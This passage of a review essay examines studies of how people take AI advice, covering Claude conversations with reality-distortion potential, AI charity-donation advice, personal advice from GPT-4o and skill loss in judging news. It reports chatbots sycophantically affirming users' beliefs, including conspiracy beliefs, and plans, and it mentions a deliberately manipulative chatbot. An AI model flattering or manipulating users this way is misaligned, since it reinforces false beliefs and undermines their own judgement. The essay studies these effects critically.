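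These rates are very low, but so many people use chatbots that the number of cases could still be large. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. They also regard their rate of adopted beliefs as a probable lower bound, because users may change their minds without saying so. However, even rare mistakes by the rating model could inflate such small figures. The 0.048% represents about 720 conversations, and a model that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 through errors alone. On a set of test conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that includes moderate cases rated as severe.

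The authority ratings had a more obvious problem, which was that they also flagged the reverse of authority projection. In the flagged conversations, users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but the second most common pattern was users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Some other flagged conversations involved role play, where a user may submit to a character without trusting the system about anything.

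### When users ask for agreement

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderate or severe for reality distortion potential, Claude agreed too enthusiastically with users' existing beliefs more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. It might agree, for example, that a user's relatives and government agencies were conspiring against her. Users typically asked for this confirmation and then built on it, making more elaborate claims as the conversation continued. It is hard to tell how much Claude's agreement influenced them, because they might have become just as convinced by writing in a diary.

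Sharma and colleagues counted two further risks, that users would let Claude make their moral judgements or their personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Programmers get feedback on Claude's code when they run it, but someone who asks whether her partner is a narcissist seldom gets feedback on the answer, and her partner isn't there to object.

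The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average. Their ratings were also more positive than average when they showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, but less positive when they had done something they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had written and feeling that "it wasn't me". People who have acquired a false belief don't know that it is false, so a company can use ratings to find advice that people regret but not advice that has misled them.

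Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the research that snapshots of conversations can't directly confirm harm. They also can't show how often users quietly accept an ordinary mistake, such as the wrong year for a treaty. The very low rates in the table are therefore compatible with the much higher rates at which people followed wrong answers in the laboratory.

### Advice about giving money away

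Researchers have to observe a decision with consequences to find out whether advice changes what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a third group decided without advice. The final sample of 572 included the participants who gave advice.

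| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Advisers who affirmed the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 | 5.64 | 87% |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 | 4.35 | 47% |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 | – | – |

Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality, and the AI as more rational and trustworthy. They "preferred" the AI only in these ratings, since they could not choose between advisers. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of charities, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. The higher ratings may partly reflect how much more the AI wrote.

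None of the differences in donations was statistically significant, but the AI may still have had an effect. The confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI could have reduced donations by a third. An analysis comparing the evidence for and against an effect found only weak evidence that AI advice made no difference. The evidence that AI and human advice had the same effect was somewhat stronger.

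The AI also gave people little reason to change their minds. It affirmed what most of them planned to do and almost never challenged anyone. The amounts it named averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had accommodated the views of the people it talked to. The experiment therefore shows little about whether people would resist an AI that told them to give everything away.

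Even so, the AI's higher trust ratings did not come with a detectable difference in behaviour. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that their manipulative chatbot strengthened people's views on investments but did not get more of them to stake money.

### Advice about health, work and relationships

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, seem to have found the opposite. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the advice.

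In the control group, whose conversations with GPT-4o were only about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice. The 16-point difference is more informative than the 75.6%, but it compares two kinds of AI advice. Measuring the effect of having an AI adviser would require a group that thought about the same problems without one. Many people may have done what they already intended to do. Someone who was already planning to see her doctor could truthfully report that she followed GPT-4o's advice to do so.

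This can't be the whole explanation, because people were more likely to report following advice they had found surprising. They were also slightly more likely to follow advice from a version of GPT-4o that had information about them (77.7%, versus 73.6% without it). The researchers randomized whether the model had this information, so the information probably caused the increase. It may have made the advice more suitable, which would be a good reason to follow it.

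Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. The researchers interpret this as a worrying failure to adjust reliance to the stakes. But the deference view described earlier predicts that people will *check* advice more when more is at stake, and the study measured only whether they followed it. A woman who asked her doctor about GPT-4o's suggestion before adopting it would be counted the same as one who adopted it without asking anyone.

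There was also hardly any bad advice to reject. The researchers used a filter to remove potentially harmful messages, but only 0.09% of all messages would have needed it. If nearly all the advice was sensible, a careful person would have followed most of it. Following it didn't make people feel better than talking about hobbies did, but the advice could still have been reasonable to accept.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

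The studies differ most in what they measured. Maier and colleagues compared the decisions of people who had advice with those of people who had none. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had followed the advice, which doesn't show what they would have done without it. If Maier and colleagues had asked the same question, most of the people who talked to the AI could have said yes, because it had endorsed their plans, and the two results would then look much alike.

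How the studies measured behavior also matters. Researchers recorded donations directly, whereas Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' memories of the previous few weeks. Participants who had spent 20 minutes getting advice may have wanted to seem to have used it, and the high figure in the hobby group suggests that some defined following advice loosely.

The tasks also differed in how much the AI could tell people that they didn't already know. Someone deciding how to split a prize knows how much she values £50 at least as well as any adviser could. But a chatbot can help someone with back pain or an unpleasant manager, who may not know what her options are. People might reasonably defer more on these problems than on splitting a prize, as the deference view recommends.

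It isn't obvious which study had higher stakes. Donating had a definite cost, but only for a participant who won the lottery. Career advice can matter far more than £97, but following it may only involve updating a CV. A fairer comparison would give people advice on the same personal problem from an AI, from a person or from nobody, and record something they then did, such as booking an appointment. Some of the advice would have to go against what they had planned.

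### What remains when the AI is gone

Regular use of an AI could also make people worse at judging claims without it. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study by Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues, who followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines with images were genuine. People were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, though about a quarter of them felt they were getting better.

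If the AI caused this decline, the net effect depends on how often people use it. For example, someone might judge 70% of headlines correctly at first, then about 85% with the AI's help (a relative increase of 21%) but only 55% without it. She would judge more headlines correctly overall than before only if she used the AI for more than half of them.

It isn't clear that the AI caused the decline. MIT News describes no comparison group that judged headlines for four weeks without AI, and such a group might also have got worse through boredom. The study used only about 50 items, and the later ones may have been harder. With 67 participants, it can suggest that people lose skill in this way but can't establish that they do.

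The researchers found that chatbots giving direct answers were more likely to encourage reliance, while those asking guiding questions were associated with better unaided judgement later. The guiding questions sometimes slowed people down at first. One participant said the chatbots had stressed checking several sources but had taught little about examining the images themselves.

A person can lose a skill without coming to trust uncritically. If she knows that her chatbot is better than she is at spotting fake news, she may sensibly stop practising. But she also needs some of that skill to notice when the chatbot is wrong. If her unaided judgement gets worse, she will notice fewer signs of error and may accept more of the chatbot's mistakes, even if she is as careful as before.

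### Evidence over months and years

The studies in this section that followed the same people lasted two to four weeks. Costello and colleagues' earlier work on conspiracy theories followed people for two months after a short conversation, not during regular use. *Tailored to you* (2026) extends the research on personal advice with a longitudinal study of personalised models. Personalisation is important because a chatbot that stores months of conversation has far more information about its user than GPT-4o had in the UK study.

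Sharma and colleagues did look at a longer period, and found that the conversations users rated were more likely to have moderate or severe potential for harm in late 2025 than in late 2024. People may have grown more trusting or more willing to discuss their problems, or a different group of users may have started rating conversations. The increase also roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

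No study described here has followed regular users for months while recording both which answers they accepted and whether those answers were right, so it is unknown whether experience teaches people which answers to doubt or only makes them stop questioning them. It is also unknown whether people's unaided judgement recovers after they stop using the AI, and whether they keep a false belief after forgetting that it came from a chatbot. A long study could lower the chatbot's accuracy partway through, while giving users some way to notice. Users who trusted the chatbot because of its record should then accept fewer of its answers.
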